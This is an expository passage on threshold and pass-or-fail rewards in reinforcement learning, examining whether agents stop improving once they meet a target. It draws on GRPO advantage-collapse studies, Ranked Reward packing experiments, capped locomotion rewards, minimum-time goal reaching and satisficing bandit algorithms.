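To measure whether an agent eases off within an attempt, researchers need to record when it first met the target and how much work it did afterwards. Suppose two agents have 200 turns each. One passes at turn 10 and submits at turn 12, while the other passes at turn 150 and submits at turn 155. The slower agent used far more turns in total, but it also stopped soon after passing. Because it had fewer turns left, it is fairer to compare the share of remaining turns each agent used after passing, which is about 1% for the fast agent and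 10% for the slow one. Researchers should also record whether the agent could see that it had passed. If it couldn't, meeting the target is unlikely to be why it stopped.

Sampling many attempts from the same policy helps establish what the model can do. Researchers often report Pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *N* attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, measured it before and after training a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics. On BoxNet, a task outside the training set, the original model solved 3.8% of problems in one attempt and 34.0% in 1,024. After training, the figures were 9.9% and 51.0%. If a few of the coding agent's 1,024 attempts reach a speedup of 5, the model can write such programs, and the question is why training does not make them more common.

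Cheng and colleagues also counted the distinct strategies in up to 16 answers per question. The average fell from 3.24 to 2.66 with training, which suggests that the model explored less. It was still improving on the mathematics benchmarks, where its success rate in a single attempt rose. Across all their tests, the success rate most often rose for one attempt and fell for 1,024 attempts.

### Two agents with the same pass rate

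The pass rate can leave out a lot. In an invented example, two agents each rewrite the same ten programs, with a threshold at a speedup of 1.05. Both produce nine passing programs and one that doesn't work.

- Agent A's speedups are 1.06, 1.06, 1.07, 1.07, 1.08, 1.08, 1.09, 1.10 and 1.12.
- Agent B's speedups are 1.06, 1.10, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.0, 2.4, 3.1 and 5.0.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
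| Average pass-or-fail reward | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| fast<sub>1.2</sub> | 0% | 70% |
| fast<sub>2</sub> | 0% | 40% |
| Median margin of passing programs | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Average speedup, failure counted as 0 | 0.97 | 1.93 |
| Median turns used after first passing | 1 | 14 |

If both agents reached these results through training on the pass-or-fail reward, their reward curves could be identical. Agent A's small margins and early stops are consistent with an agent that settles for the target. Agent B's results show that the tasks allow larger gains, so a limit in the tasks can't explain Agent A's small margins.

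The difference between the two agents may not be due to the threshold. Agent B may be a more capable model, or it may have begun training with better habits. The comparison would be much stronger evidence that the threshold was the cause if the agents were copies of one model and only agent B had trained on an uncapped reward.

### Groups in which every attempt earns the same

Researchers who train with GRPO can also monitor how many groups have identical rewards and therefore produce no update. With a pass-or-fail reward, a success rate *p* and *G* independent attempts, the probability of such a group is

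$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

With groups of 8 attempts, the share of groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail is 0.8% at a success rate of 50%, 43% at 90% and 92% at 99%. It is also 43% at a success rate of 10%, because all eight attempts then often fail. A high share can therefore mean that the problems are too easy or too hard, and only the all-correct groups have reached the maximum reward.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call this share the advantage collapse rate. They count a group as collapsed if the standard deviation of its rewards is below 0.000001. To test whether the rate predicts the outcome of training, they trained language models on mathematics problems in 245 setups, one for each combination of five model sizes, seven difficulty levels and seven group sizes. They compared the average collapse rate over the first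 100 training steps with final accuracy on MATH-500, a set of test problems.

The correlation was −0.785, and a straight line through the results explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy:

$$\text{final accuracy} = 51.4 - 29.6 \times \text{collapse rate}$$

The line predicts an accuracy of 45.5% for a collapse rate of 0.2 and 33.6% for a rate of 0.6. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as showing that collapse strongly predicts stagnation in training. But the study correlated collapse with final accuracy, which can be low without a plateau. The setups also differed in ways that affect accuracy directly. For example, a small model fails more often, which produces both more all-wrong groups and a lower final score, so the correlation cannot show how much the collapse itself reduced accuracy.

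He and colleagues varied only the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the collapse rate from 0.46 to 0.08, but accuracy peaked at temperatures between 0.3 and 0.5. They conclude that a low collapse rate is necessary but not sufficient for good performance.

Their most direct evidence comes from repairing the collapsed groups by adding imaginary rewards to the calculation of each group's mean and standard deviation. For example, eight correct answers and one imaginary reward of 0.5 have a mean of 0.94, so every correct answer gets a positive advantage. The table gives the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over five runs.

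| Groups repaired | All-wrong groups | All-correct groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 15.2% | 58.6% |
| All-correct only | 23.6% | 4.2% | 60.8% |
| All-wrong only | 9.1% | 14.5% | 63.2% |
| Both | 8.7% | 6.3% | 67.2% |

Repairing the all-correct groups alone raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs. Repairing the all-wrong groups raised it by 4.6 points. Most of the collapse in this experiment therefore came from problems the model was failing, and a flat reward above the target cannot explain that part.

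All six models in the main comparison scored lower on GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems, after the baseline, ordinary GRPO training, than before it. One fell from 86.3% to 65.3%, although the untrained models had an advantage because they were scored on the better of two prompts. The repair might help less in a setup where baseline training did not lower scores.

Yang, Wang and colleagues got mixed results from a similar fix. They trained models only on problems that the original model had answered correctly eight times out of eight, and added imaginary rewards of 0 to groups in which every answer was correct. Adding three such rewards raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score over eight benchmarks from 28.93 with ordinary GRPO to 30.70, but lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 38.74 to 35.87. Restoring differences in reward does not reliably help if every correct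 answer still receives the same advantage.

Even ordinary GRPO improved the larger model on these problems, from 35.76 to 38.74. One likely reason is that a model can answer correctly eight times out of eight and still fail sometimes. A model with a 95% success rate gets all eight right about two times in three, so some later groups will contain failures to learn from.

The collapse rate can also rise because training is going well. In a run that added deliberately wrong answers to saturated groups, Yang, Wang and colleagues found 443 newly saturated problems by step 80, while accuracy on a separate set of competition problems rose from 22% to 33%. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) reports that almost every problem gave a usable signal early in training and that deviations developed later. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) uses a related measure, the share of advantages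 within 0.1 of zero, and found that after training, advantages were most concentrated near zero in groups with an average reward close to 1. A rising collapse rate is therefore most informative alongside a performance score and separate counts of all-correct and all-wrong groups.

### Estimating where a curve will level off

A run may end while its curve is still bending, which leaves open whether it was about to flatten. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, estimate the eventual ceiling by fitting an S-shaped curve:

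$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R*<sub>C</sub> is the pass rate after an amount of computation *C*, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting pass rate, and *A* is the ceiling, or asymptote. The run makes half of its total gain by *C*<sub>mid</sub>, and *B* determines how steeply the curve rises. With *B* = 1.7, the value fitted to the longest run, the run makes 98% of its gain by ten times *C*<sub>mid</sub>.

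Khatri and colleagues fitted their S-shaped curve to results on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training, sampling 16 answers per problem every 100 steps. In their longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. The S-shaped curve predicted 0.645 from the first half of the run. A power law, another common choice, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data and 0.74 when they left out more of the early results. The predicted plateau therefore depends on the type of curve. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so they treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise.

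Khatri and colleagues always gave correct answers a reward of +1 and incorrect ones −1, but the ceiling moved when they changed other parts of the setup. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers, larger batches, a larger model and leaving out problems on which every answer earned the same reward also raised it. The plateau at 0.52 was therefore partly due to rounding errors, though a researcher who saw only that run might have blamed the pass-or-fail reward.

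The effect of a change also depends on the rest of the setup. When researchers started from their best combination and reversed one choice at a time, most versions reached similar ceilings. Cheng and colleagues found that fitted curves predicted later performance more reliably for some training data and types of task than for others. A ceiling on the pass rate also doesn't measure the margin by which programs pass. Agents A and B could have the same fitted ceiling of 0.9 while only agent B's programs kept getting faster.

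### Testing whether the reward is responsible

To establish that the reward caused a plateau, a researcher has to change the reward and keep everything else the same. The most direct way is to train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with the threshold reward and one with an uncapped reward, and compare their speedups. The rewards should differ only in shape, so both should arrive equally often, as they did in Dai and colleagues' comparison. Their scale matters too, because rewards between 0 and 5 can produce larger updates than rewards between 0 and 1 if the training method does not normalize them. Each reward also needs several runs, so that chance differences between runs are not mistaken for an effect of the reward.

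If the uncapped reward leads to faster programs, the threshold was probably limiting the agent. If it doesn't, the threshold may still have been limiting the agent, because an uncapped reward has its own problems, such as sensitivity to timing errors.

Moving only the threshold avoids this difficulty, since the reward keeps its shape. In the earlier model of an agent with noisy results, with noise of 0.1 and a cost of 0.5, the agent aims 0.20 above the threshold wherever the threshold is, as long as the target remains worth reaching. Raising the threshold from 1 to 1.3 should therefore raise the agent's average quality from 1.20 to 1.50. If agent A's speedups settle around 1.08 with a threshold of 1.05, the researcher could train another copy with a threshold of 1.15. Speedups just above 1.15 would suggest that the threshold was the cause. If speedups stayed around 1.08 and the pass rate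 fell to almost zero, that could mean either that the model had reached its limit or that it passed too rarely to learn from the new reward. Small increases in the threshold reduce the risk of the model passing too rarely.

Continuing training from the plateau with a new reward tests whether the agent can still improve. The researcher copies the model at the plateau and trains one copy with the old reward and one with the new reward for the same number of updates. The copy with the old reward is necessary because the original run may have ended too early. If only the copy with the new reward improves, the old reward was limiting the agent. If neither improves, the agent may have reached its limit, or it may no longer produce the faster programs that the new reward would favour. Sampling a thousand attempts per task can help distinguish these cases.

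Yang, Wang and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one, since their models began with the maximum reward on every training problem. They added a second score to the pass-or-fail reward and compared the results with ordinary GRPO. A score from a reward model, a network that rates the quality of answers, raised the larger model's benchmark average from 38.74 to 40.24 and the smaller model's from 28.93 to 29.62. A score that rewarded answers for taking a different approach from others in their group lowered the averages to 35.11 and 27.97. Their table gives no error margins, so the smaller differences may be noise. The larger model's drop of 3.6 points shows why this test needs more than one new reward. If they had tried only the score for different approaches, they might have concluded that the larger model had nothing left to learn from these problems.

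## Experiments in simulated control, games and packing

Laterre and colleagues came close to such a test in a 2018 packing experiment. They trained agents on the same kind of problem and varied how they converted the final score into a reward. One agent learned from the score itself, which rises with every improvement up to a perfect packing. The others learned from Ranked Reward, their relative reward, whose threshold rises as the agent gets better.

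### A threshold that rises with the agent

Ranked Reward imitates self-play in two-player games. A program that learns chess or Go by playing against itself always meets an opponent of its own strength, so it neither wins nor loses every game. A packing problem has no opponent, so Laterre and colleagues made the agent compete against its own recent results.

In each round of training, the agent packs 50 new sets of items. It chooses each placement with a tree search, which simulates 300 continuations and uses a neural network to pick the promising ones. When all the items are in place, the packing gets a score of up to 1. The threshold is the score at a chosen percentile of a buffer that holds the latest 250 scores. A packing that beats the threshold earns +1, and one that falls short earns −1. The network then trains on the placements and rewards from the last 500 packings before the next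 round.

The percentile determines which improvements earn more reward. Suppose the buffer holds the invented scores below. A score that ties the threshold earns +1 or −1 at random, so its reward averages 0.

| Score | Times in the buffer | Unranked reward | Threshold at 50th percentile | At 75th | At 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 100 | 0.87 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.91 | 70 | 0.91 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
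| 0.95 | 45 | 0.95 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1.00 | 35 | 1.00 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Without ranking, a perfect packing earns only 0.05 more than the next best. With the threshold at the 75th percentile, it earns 1 more on average. The gap grows to 2 once perfect packings make up more than a quarter of the buffer, because the threshold then reaches 1. At the 50th percentile, the two packings currently earn the same reward. At the 90th percentile, a packing that scores 0.95 earns no more than one that scores 0.87, and only 35 of the 250 packings earn a positive reward.

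The random tie-break keeps an agent from settling at its current level. An agent that always scored 0.95 would tie with the threshold every time and win only half of those ties, while any better packing would always win. Perfect scores always earn +1 because the agent cannot improve on them.

On problems with 10 items, the 75th percentile gave the best training results in both two and three dimensions. All three thresholds led to higher average scores, more perfect packings and faster learning than the unranked score did. In two dimensions, the unranked agent produced mostly good packings but did not clearly settle on perfect ones. Laterre and colleagues suggest that 1.0, the score for a perfect packing, and the next score down, which they give as 0.96, may have been too close for the agent to distinguish effectively. They attribute the slow learning at the 50th percentile to the many imperfect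 packings that still earned +1. At the 90th, few packings earned +1 early on, so the agent had less to learn from.

Testing the trained networks without the tree search changed the ranking of the rewards. The table gives the average scores for the smallest and largest problems.

| Reward in training | 2D, 10 items | 2D, 50 items | 3D, 10 items | 3D, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unranked score | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.807 | 0.762 |
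| 50th percentile | 0.953 | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.838 |
| 75th percentile | 0.926 | 0.952 | 0.903 | 0.816 |
| 90th percentile | 0.950 | 0.958 | 0.871 | 0.817 |

In two dimensions, the 75th percentile had the lowest average of the four at every problem size, although the differences were smaller than the spread of the individual results. In three dimensions, every ranked version beat the unranked one by 0.045 to 0.096, and the 50th percentile did best on the larger problems. Laterre and colleagues tentatively suggest that the higher thresholds did worse because an opponent can be too strong. If the agent loses even when it plays much better than usual, it learns little from playing well.

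A reward that is flat above its threshold can thus train a better agent than one that rewards every improvement, at least if the threshold keeps rising. The experiment does not show whether the rise helped, because Laterre and colleagues did not test a fixed threshold. Ranking also changed the scale of the reward. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of neural tree search outside games, notes that the best search settings depend on the range of the rewards, so part of the benefit may come from having rewards between −1 and 1. The unranked packing scores cluster near the top of their range. Testing unranked scores stretched to fill the range from −1 to 1 would have separated the effect of scale from that of the threshold.

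The threshold also compares scores from different problems, so a good packing of an awkward set of items can earn −1 because the previous sets were easier. Laterre and colleagues had the agent attempt the same problem several times, much as GRPO later did for language models, but saw no further improvement. Their problems were all similarly hard, so the comparison across problems was already fair.

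A few later studies used ranked rewards. *Beyond Games* lists three publications that use them and several that use simpler kinds of self-competition, and says it is unclear whether the simpler kinds offer the same advantage. *Tackling Morpion Solitaire with AlphaZero-like Ranked Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applied the method to a pencil-and-paper puzzle in which the player tries to draw as many lines as possible. This version kept the random tie-break but had no exception for a perfect score. The agent also generated its training games without tree search, which took too long on a puzzle with so many positions.

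### A plateau at the "solved" score

A threshold can also influence an agent indirectly, through the process that designs its reward. Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to produce rewards that help agents learn faster. In each of 50 rounds, an outer loop created 16 versions of a reward network with small random changes, trained a new agent with each version, and moved the network towards the changes that had worked best.

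The outer loop tried to minimize

$$n_{tr} + 100 \times \max(0,\; C_{sol} - C_{fin}).$$

Here *n*<sub>tr</sub> is the number of training steps the agent needed to solve the task, *C*<sub>fin</sub> is its return at the end of training, and *C*<sub>sol</sub> is the return that counts as solving the task. For Half Cheetah, they set *C*<sub>sol</sub> to 3,000. Suppose one reward network produces an agent that solves the task in 50,000 steps and ends with a return of 3,000, while another produces an agent that needs 55,000 steps but ends with 6,000. The objective is 50,000 for the first and 55,000 for the second, so the outer loop ranks the first network higher even though its agent ends with half the return.

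Two network types trained good Half Cheetah agents faster than the others, but the agents' returns levelled off at about 3,000. Ferreira and colleagues write that this "may be due to" the objective, which gives no credit for further improvement once a network's agents have solved the task. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a return of 3,000 is an average reward of 3 per step. If each of the six torques stays between −1 and 1, the force penalty is at most 0.6 per step, so the robot averaged about 3 to 3.6 metres per second.

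One of the two types replaced the original reward, and the other added its own reward to it. The original reward has no cap, so when agents of the second type levelled off, they could still have earned more of it by running faster. If the objective caused the levelling off, it did so by favouring learned rewards that led quickly to a return of 3,000 and not necessarily beyond it. Neither type uses the potential-based form, which Ng and colleagues proved does not change which policy is best, so the added rewards could have changed it.

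The main evidence for this explanation is how close the plateau lay to the threshold in 25 runs (five reward networks, each training five agents). Ferreira and colleagues also tried an objective based on the area under the learning curve, which does give credit for returns above 3,000, and report that it generally gave similar results across their tasks. That counts somewhat against the explanation, although their summary is mostly about how fast the agents learned. A more direct test would be to raise the solved score to 4,500 and see whether the plateau moved with it.

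Ferreira and colleagues also used the learned rewards to train a different kind of agent, and some of these rewards led to higher final returns on Half Cheetah than training without them.

### Running and walking with a speed cap

All but one of the tasks in the 2018 DeepMind Control Suite limit the reward to at most 1 per step. Tassa and colleagues chose this limit so that a standard episode of 1,000 steps has a maximum return of 1,000 on these tasks, which makes learning curves easy to read and average. They build many of the rewards with a function called tolerance, which returns 1 for any value within a range the designer specifies. Outside that range, it returns 0 or, optionally, a value that decreases gradually.

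*Task Aware Dreamer for Task Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a walking task for the Walker, a two-legged robot, in which any speed of at least 1 metre per second earns the full speed term. This term is multiplied by a similar term for the robot's height, so an upright Walker earns the same full reward at 1 metre per second as at 2. The Humanoid, a robot with 21 joints, has separate tasks for standing, walking and running, with desired speeds of 0, 1 and 10 metres per second.

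Some designers also penalize overshooting. In *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), a framework for simulating animal movement, the reward peaks at a target speed and falls linearly to 0 at twice that speed. The table compares it with three other rewards, assuming the robot stays upright and the target speed is 1 metre per second.

| Reward per step | At 1 m/s | At 1.5 m/s | At 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 1 | 1 | 1 |
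| Control Suite Cheetah, running | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Half Cheetah, before the force penalty | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| *MIMIC-MJX* | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

A tutorial in *dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar idea. A simulated creature has to press a button with a force between 5 and 10 units, and its reward is the share of the time that the force is within this range. Pressing harder than 10 earns nothing, so the agent has a reason to limit its force that the Walker lacks.

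In the running Cheetah task, the reward cap of 10 metres per second is out of reach, so the return is 100 times the average forward speed. A return of 700 means an average of 7 metres per second. In the walking Walker task, a return of 1,000 shows only that the robot stayed upright and its speed never fell below 1 metre per second.

The Walker's speed varies within each stride, so an average somewhat above the cap would not show that it was trying to exceed the cap. If its speed varies by 0.2 metres per second on either side of the average, it needs to average 1.2 metres per second to earn the full reward at every time step.

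*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) adds a force penalty, which grows with the total size of the actions, to several Control Suite tasks, including Walker walking and Cheetah running, to find more efficient solutions. The penalty should make the Walker use less force once it reaches its threshold. The Cheetah still earns another 0.1 for each extra metre per second, so its best speed depends on how much force the extra speed requires.

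*Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations* (2022) replaces the gradual rewards with hard speed thresholds, set at 5 for the Cheetah and 1.3 for the Hopper, a one-legged robot. The agents also learn from demonstrations by an expert trained to run only slightly above the threshold, at a speed between 5 and 6 for the Cheetah. If an agent settled at 5.5, the reason could be the flat reward above the threshold or the demonstrations. Demonstrations at a speed of 8 would help to separate the two explanations.

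### Rewards for arriving sooner

A designer can encourage an agent to reach a goal position quickly by penalizing it for every step until it arrives. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared this minimum-time reward with two others. The main task was Reacher, in which a simulated two-jointed arm has to move its fingertip to a target that is large in the easy version and small in the hard one.

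| | Reward per step | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding reward | 1 inside the target, minus the distance to it outside | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact reward | 1 inside the target, 0 outside | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time reward | −1 | When the fingertip is in the target and has almost stopped |

With the minimum-time reward, an arm that ran out of time moved to a new starting position and tried again for the same target. The step penalties kept adding up, and each restart brought an extra penalty. In one example, an agent with a limit of 100 steps and a restart penalty of 20 fails three times and then reaches the target in 25 steps, for a return of −385.

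Vasan and colleagues trained 30 agents with each reward, using the same algorithm and settings, and tested every trained agent on 500 episodes. Agents with the guiding reward learned fastest. Those with the minimum-time reward learned more slowly and less consistently, but their final policies were better. They reached the target about three times as fast as the others in the easy version and about twice as fast in the hard one, and they stayed in it longer. When scored by the guiding reward, the minimum-time agents matched the agents trained on it in the easy version and surpassed them in the hard one.

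The task definition partly explains the longer stays, because only the minimum-time agents had to come almost to a stop. The other agents often failed to do so when tested on the minimum-time task. The stopping requirement is less likely to explain the faster arrivals, since braking takes time.

In principle, the contact reward should encourage speed as strongly as the minimum-time reward. With their discount factor of 0.99, an agent that arrives at step 50 instead of step 100 and then stays in the target gains about 24 points under either reward. The difference may come from how much the agents practised reaching the target. An agent that has learned to arrive in 50 steps spends the other 950 steps of a contact episode in or near the target, where the reward is flat. With the minimum-time reward, the episode ends on arrival, so the same 1,000 steps give it about 20 journeys to learn from.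 Vasan and colleagues did not test this explanation. They could test it by ending contact episodes soon after arrival and adding the value of staying in the target to the final reward.

The comparison therefore shows the advantage of a whole task design, including the reward, the ending and the need to stop. It is still evidence that a goal-reaching agent can keep improving after it reliably meets its target. These agents had an incentive to get faster after learning to reach the target, and those with the least informative reward per step ended up fastest.

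The design works only if the agent sometimes reaches the goal by chance at the start. Vasan and colleagues found that the number of times an untrained policy hit the target in 20,000 steps was a good predictor of how well training would go, and they aimed for at least 10 hits. The time limit on each attempt affected this number. An untrained Franka robot arm, which had to bring its camera close to a bean bag, averaged 12.6 hits with a 3-second limit and 7.8 with a 30-second limit. A longer limit gives the arm more time to reach the target but can leave it stuck in an unhelpful position.

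They also trained four real robots with the minimum-time reward, using camera images and five runs for each robot. For the two robot arms, they compared the results with those from a guiding reward. The minimum-time policies reached the target only marginally faster and kept it in view longer.

The guiding reward for the arms had a cap, which complicates this comparison. It increased with the number of red target pixels in the camera image, counting those near the centre more, up to a maximum of 4. According to the reward formula, it reached that maximum when the weighted pixels amounted to 0.5% of the image. For one of the arms, the minimum-time episode ended only when the target filled more than 1.5% of the image. An arm with the guiding reward could therefore reach the cap before it was close enough to finish the minimum-time task. Moving closer would then have earned no more reward, which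 might explain some of the small difference in speed.

### Tightening the threshold during training

If an agent has no reason to do better than its threshold, the designer can tighten the threshold as the agent improves. Vasan and colleagues did this with the two robot arms, requiring them to get closer to the target as training went on. They presented a single demonstration and did not compare it with an arm trained at a fixed threshold, so the result shows that the method can work but not how much it helps.

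The timing of the changes matters, as *One RL to See Them All* (2025) illustrates. In that experiment, a model that processes images and text learned to draw boxes around objects. The reward depended on whether the area shared by the model's box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, exceeded a threshold. A high threshold permits only small errors. If the correct box is 100 pixels wide and the model's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the ratio is 0.82. For a ratio of 0.99, the error can be at most half a pixel.

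The researchers compared a fixed schedule, which tightened the threshold in three stages, with an adaptive one that aimed for a chosen success rate. With a target success rate of 90%, the threshold stalled at about 0.85, so the model never had to become highly precise. With a target of 70% or less, the threshold rose to 0.99 too early, so the model rarely earned a reward and training became unstable. The researchers preferred the fixed schedule because it was more stable and easier to interpret. The adaptive schedule still required someone to choose the target success rate, and a poor choice could cause either problem.

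Ranked Reward also adapts its threshold, but bases it on the agent's recent scores. With the threshold at the 75th percentile, about a quarter of recent attempts score at least that high, so the threshold cannot rise far above what the agent already achieves. But if the agent's scores stop rising, the threshold does too. Neither method can raise performance beyond what the agent discovers through its own attempts.

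A designer can keep the reward the same and make the task harder. Many training programmes do this with a promotion threshold, the success rate that an agent must reach before it moves to the next level. *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Navigation in Unknown Curved Tubular Conduit* (2025) trained a simulated drone to fly through pipes with increasingly tight bends. The researchers chose moderate promotion thresholds because they wanted steady progress rather than the highest possible success rate. They expected a threshold above 90% to keep the drone at the intermediate levels for too long, but they do not report a run that tested this.

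Experiments with language models suggest that a promotion threshold's effect depends on whether the agent can reach it. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy* (2025), the strictest setting left the model stuck at every level. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), however, thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 eventually led to indistinguishable performance.

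Harder tasks help an agent that has met its target because it starts failing again and can learn from those failures. But the choice of tasks matters as well as their difficulty. *DeliveryGym* (2026) simulates delivery shifts. It regularly tests the agent for common failures, such as traffic violations and poor coordination of competing orders, and gives it more practice at whatever it does worst, without using a promotion threshold. After 100 training updates, agents trained this way earned 18% more per shift than agents that practised all the skills equally, 14% more than agents given the same amount of extra practice on randomly chosen skills, and 10% more than agents whose extra practice was based only on their initial weaknesses.

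## Experiments with agents built to aim at a target

A designer can also build the target into the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, so that the agent stops searching once it has found something good enough. The economist Herbert Simon described this kind of choice in the 1950s as a model for organisms with limited information and computing capacity. *Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2016) explains that he made the word "satisficing" from "satisfy" and "suffice", and illustrated it with an animal looking for food. If the animal must find food on at least half of its trips to survive, its target, or aspiration level, is 0.5.

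Researchers mostly study satisficing in bandit problems, where an agent chooses repeatedly among several options. In the simplest version, each option pays 1 with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know, and 0 otherwise. An agent built to find the best option has to keep checking the others in case one is better, while a satisficing agent can stop as soon as one option exceeds its aspiration level.

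### The Risk-sensitive Satisficing rule

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, analysed a rule called Risk-sensitive Satisficing, or RS. The agent gives each option *i* the value

$$I_i = \frac{n_i}{N}\,(E_i - R)$$

and chooses the option with the highest value. Here *n*<sub>i</sub>/*N* is the option's share of all trials so far, *E*<sub>i</sub> is its average reward and *R* is the aspiration level.

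Suppose option A gives a reward 40% of the time and option B 60% of the time. The agent has tried A 20 times and B 5 times, and its averages happen to match the true probabilities. The table gives the values for three aspiration levels.

| Aspiration level | Value of A | Value of B | Next choice | Later choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, below both | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | A | Probably always A |
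| 0.5, between them | 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.08 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | B | Probably always B |
| 0.7, above both | 0.8 × (−0.3) = −0.24 | 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.02 | B | Both, indefinitely |

Multiplying all values by the total number of trials makes the later choices easier to see and doesn't change the values' order. Each new trial of an option then changes that option's value by an average of its success probability minus the aspiration level, and doesn't affect the other option's value.

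With a level of 0.3, A's multiplied value is 2.0 and rises by about 0.1 per trial, while B's stays at 1.5. The agent has stopped exploring and settled on the worse option because it has tried that option more often. With a level of 0.5, only B is good enough. If a few lucky trials had made A look better than 0.5, its value would then have fallen by about 0.1 per trial until the agent gave it up.

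With a level of 0.7, the agent never stops exploring. B's multiplied value starts at −0.5 and falls by about 0.1 per trial, so it reaches A's value of −6 after about 55 trials, and the agent goes back to A. Since A's value falls three times as fast, the agent ends up choosing B three times as often as A. It averages 0.55 per trial, but would average 0.6 by always choosing B. The further the target is out of reach, the closer the agent comes to choosing at random. With a level of 1.0, for example, it would choose B only 60% of the time and average 0.52.

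The rule is "risk-sensitive" because the agent prefers less familiar options when no option meets the level and more familiar ones when at least one does. Similarly, the soccer team in McMillen and Veloso's example attacks when it is behind and defends when it is ahead.

### What satisficing rules guarantee

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi proved that, if at least one option's success probability is above the aspiration level, an RS agent eventually chooses only options above the level. An agent that kept choosing an option below the level would drive that option's value down without limit, and a better option would overtake it. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent finds the best option, and with a level of 0.3 the agent may not find it.

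Tamatsukuri and Takahashi also studied regret, the expected reward an agent loses by not choosing the best option every time. For an agent with no prior information about the payoffs, regret must keep growing, at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of trials. They argue that the regret of RS stays below a fixed limit if the aspiration level lies midway between the success probabilities of the best and second-best options. Only the best option then meets the aspiration level, so satisficing is the same as maximizing.

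For two options with success probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, their formula gives a limit of about 50 lost successes, however long the agent continues. For 0.501 and 0.499, the limit is about 500. In their simulations, averaged over 1,000 runs, regret stayed below the limit, and after a million trials the agent was choosing the better option almost every time, even in the harder case. They acknowledge that their proof relies on approximations, such as treating the trials as independent, and that the limit could therefore be inaccurate.

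The bigger practical problem is that a designer seldom knows the values of the best two options. In a simulation with 100 options, RS had this information and found the best option faster than UCB1-Tuned, a standard method that did not have it. A fairer comparison is with a simpler satisficing rule that had the same aspiration level. This rule takes the best-looking option if it meets the level and otherwise chooses at random. Its regret rose rapidly because it made so many random choices, so the advantage of RS does not come from the aspiration level alone.

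In *Algorithms for Satisficing in Reinforcement Learning*, Michel (2024) measures loss as the amount by which an option's reward falls below the target level, which suits satisficing better. If the level is 0.5, choosing an option with a reward of 0.6 counts as no loss, even if another option offers 0.9, while choosing one with a reward of 0.4 counts as a loss of 0.1. He proved that the simple rule with random exploration has a limited total loss as long as some option exceeds the level. The designer no longer has to know which two values to aim between.

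The limit depends on how high the level is. For options A and B, Michel's formula gives about 40 with a level of 0.5, but about 3,800 with a level of 0.59. When the level is just below the best option's average reward, a little bad luck can make that option look inadequate and restart the search. These figures are upper limits, so actual losses may be much smaller.

Satisficing can also mean accepting some uncertainty. Reverdy and colleagues distinguish between satisfaction, where an option exceeds the level, and sufficiency, where the agent is confident enough that it does. An agent that accepts 95% confidence can stop exploring after a finite number of trials. They concluded that an agent that demands certainty must keep exploring and accumulate losses without limit. Michel disputes this conclusion, pointing out that they borrowed their proof from a problem in which the agent has to find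 every option above the level, whereas a satisficing agent needs only one.

### Adjusting a target that is out of reach

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, tested what happens when no option can meet the aspiration level. They simulated problems with eight options, drew each success probability at random between 0 and 1, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. With the level fixed at 1.0, RS's regret grew linearly, as it would for options A and B.

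They then let the agent lower its level as evidence accumulated. For two options, if B has the better average so far, the new level is

$$R' = E_B + \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\,(E_B - E_A), \qquad \tau = e^{-n_A D},$$

unless this is higher than the original level, in which case the original stays. *D* measures how hard it is to reconcile A's results with a success probability as high as B's average. With averages of 0.4 and 0.6, it is 0.081. After 5 trials of A, the level is still 1.0. After 20 trials it is 0.65, and after 60 it is 0.602. With more than two options, the agent makes this calculation for each of the others and uses the highest result.

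The adjusted level always stays slightly above the best average so far, so the agent never becomes fully satisfied. At a level of 0.65, it would choose B about five times as often as A, and at 0.602 more than a hundred times as often. An agent that fails to reach its target therefore ends up behaving much like a maximizer. Ranked Reward adjusts in the other direction, raising a threshold the agent has already reached.

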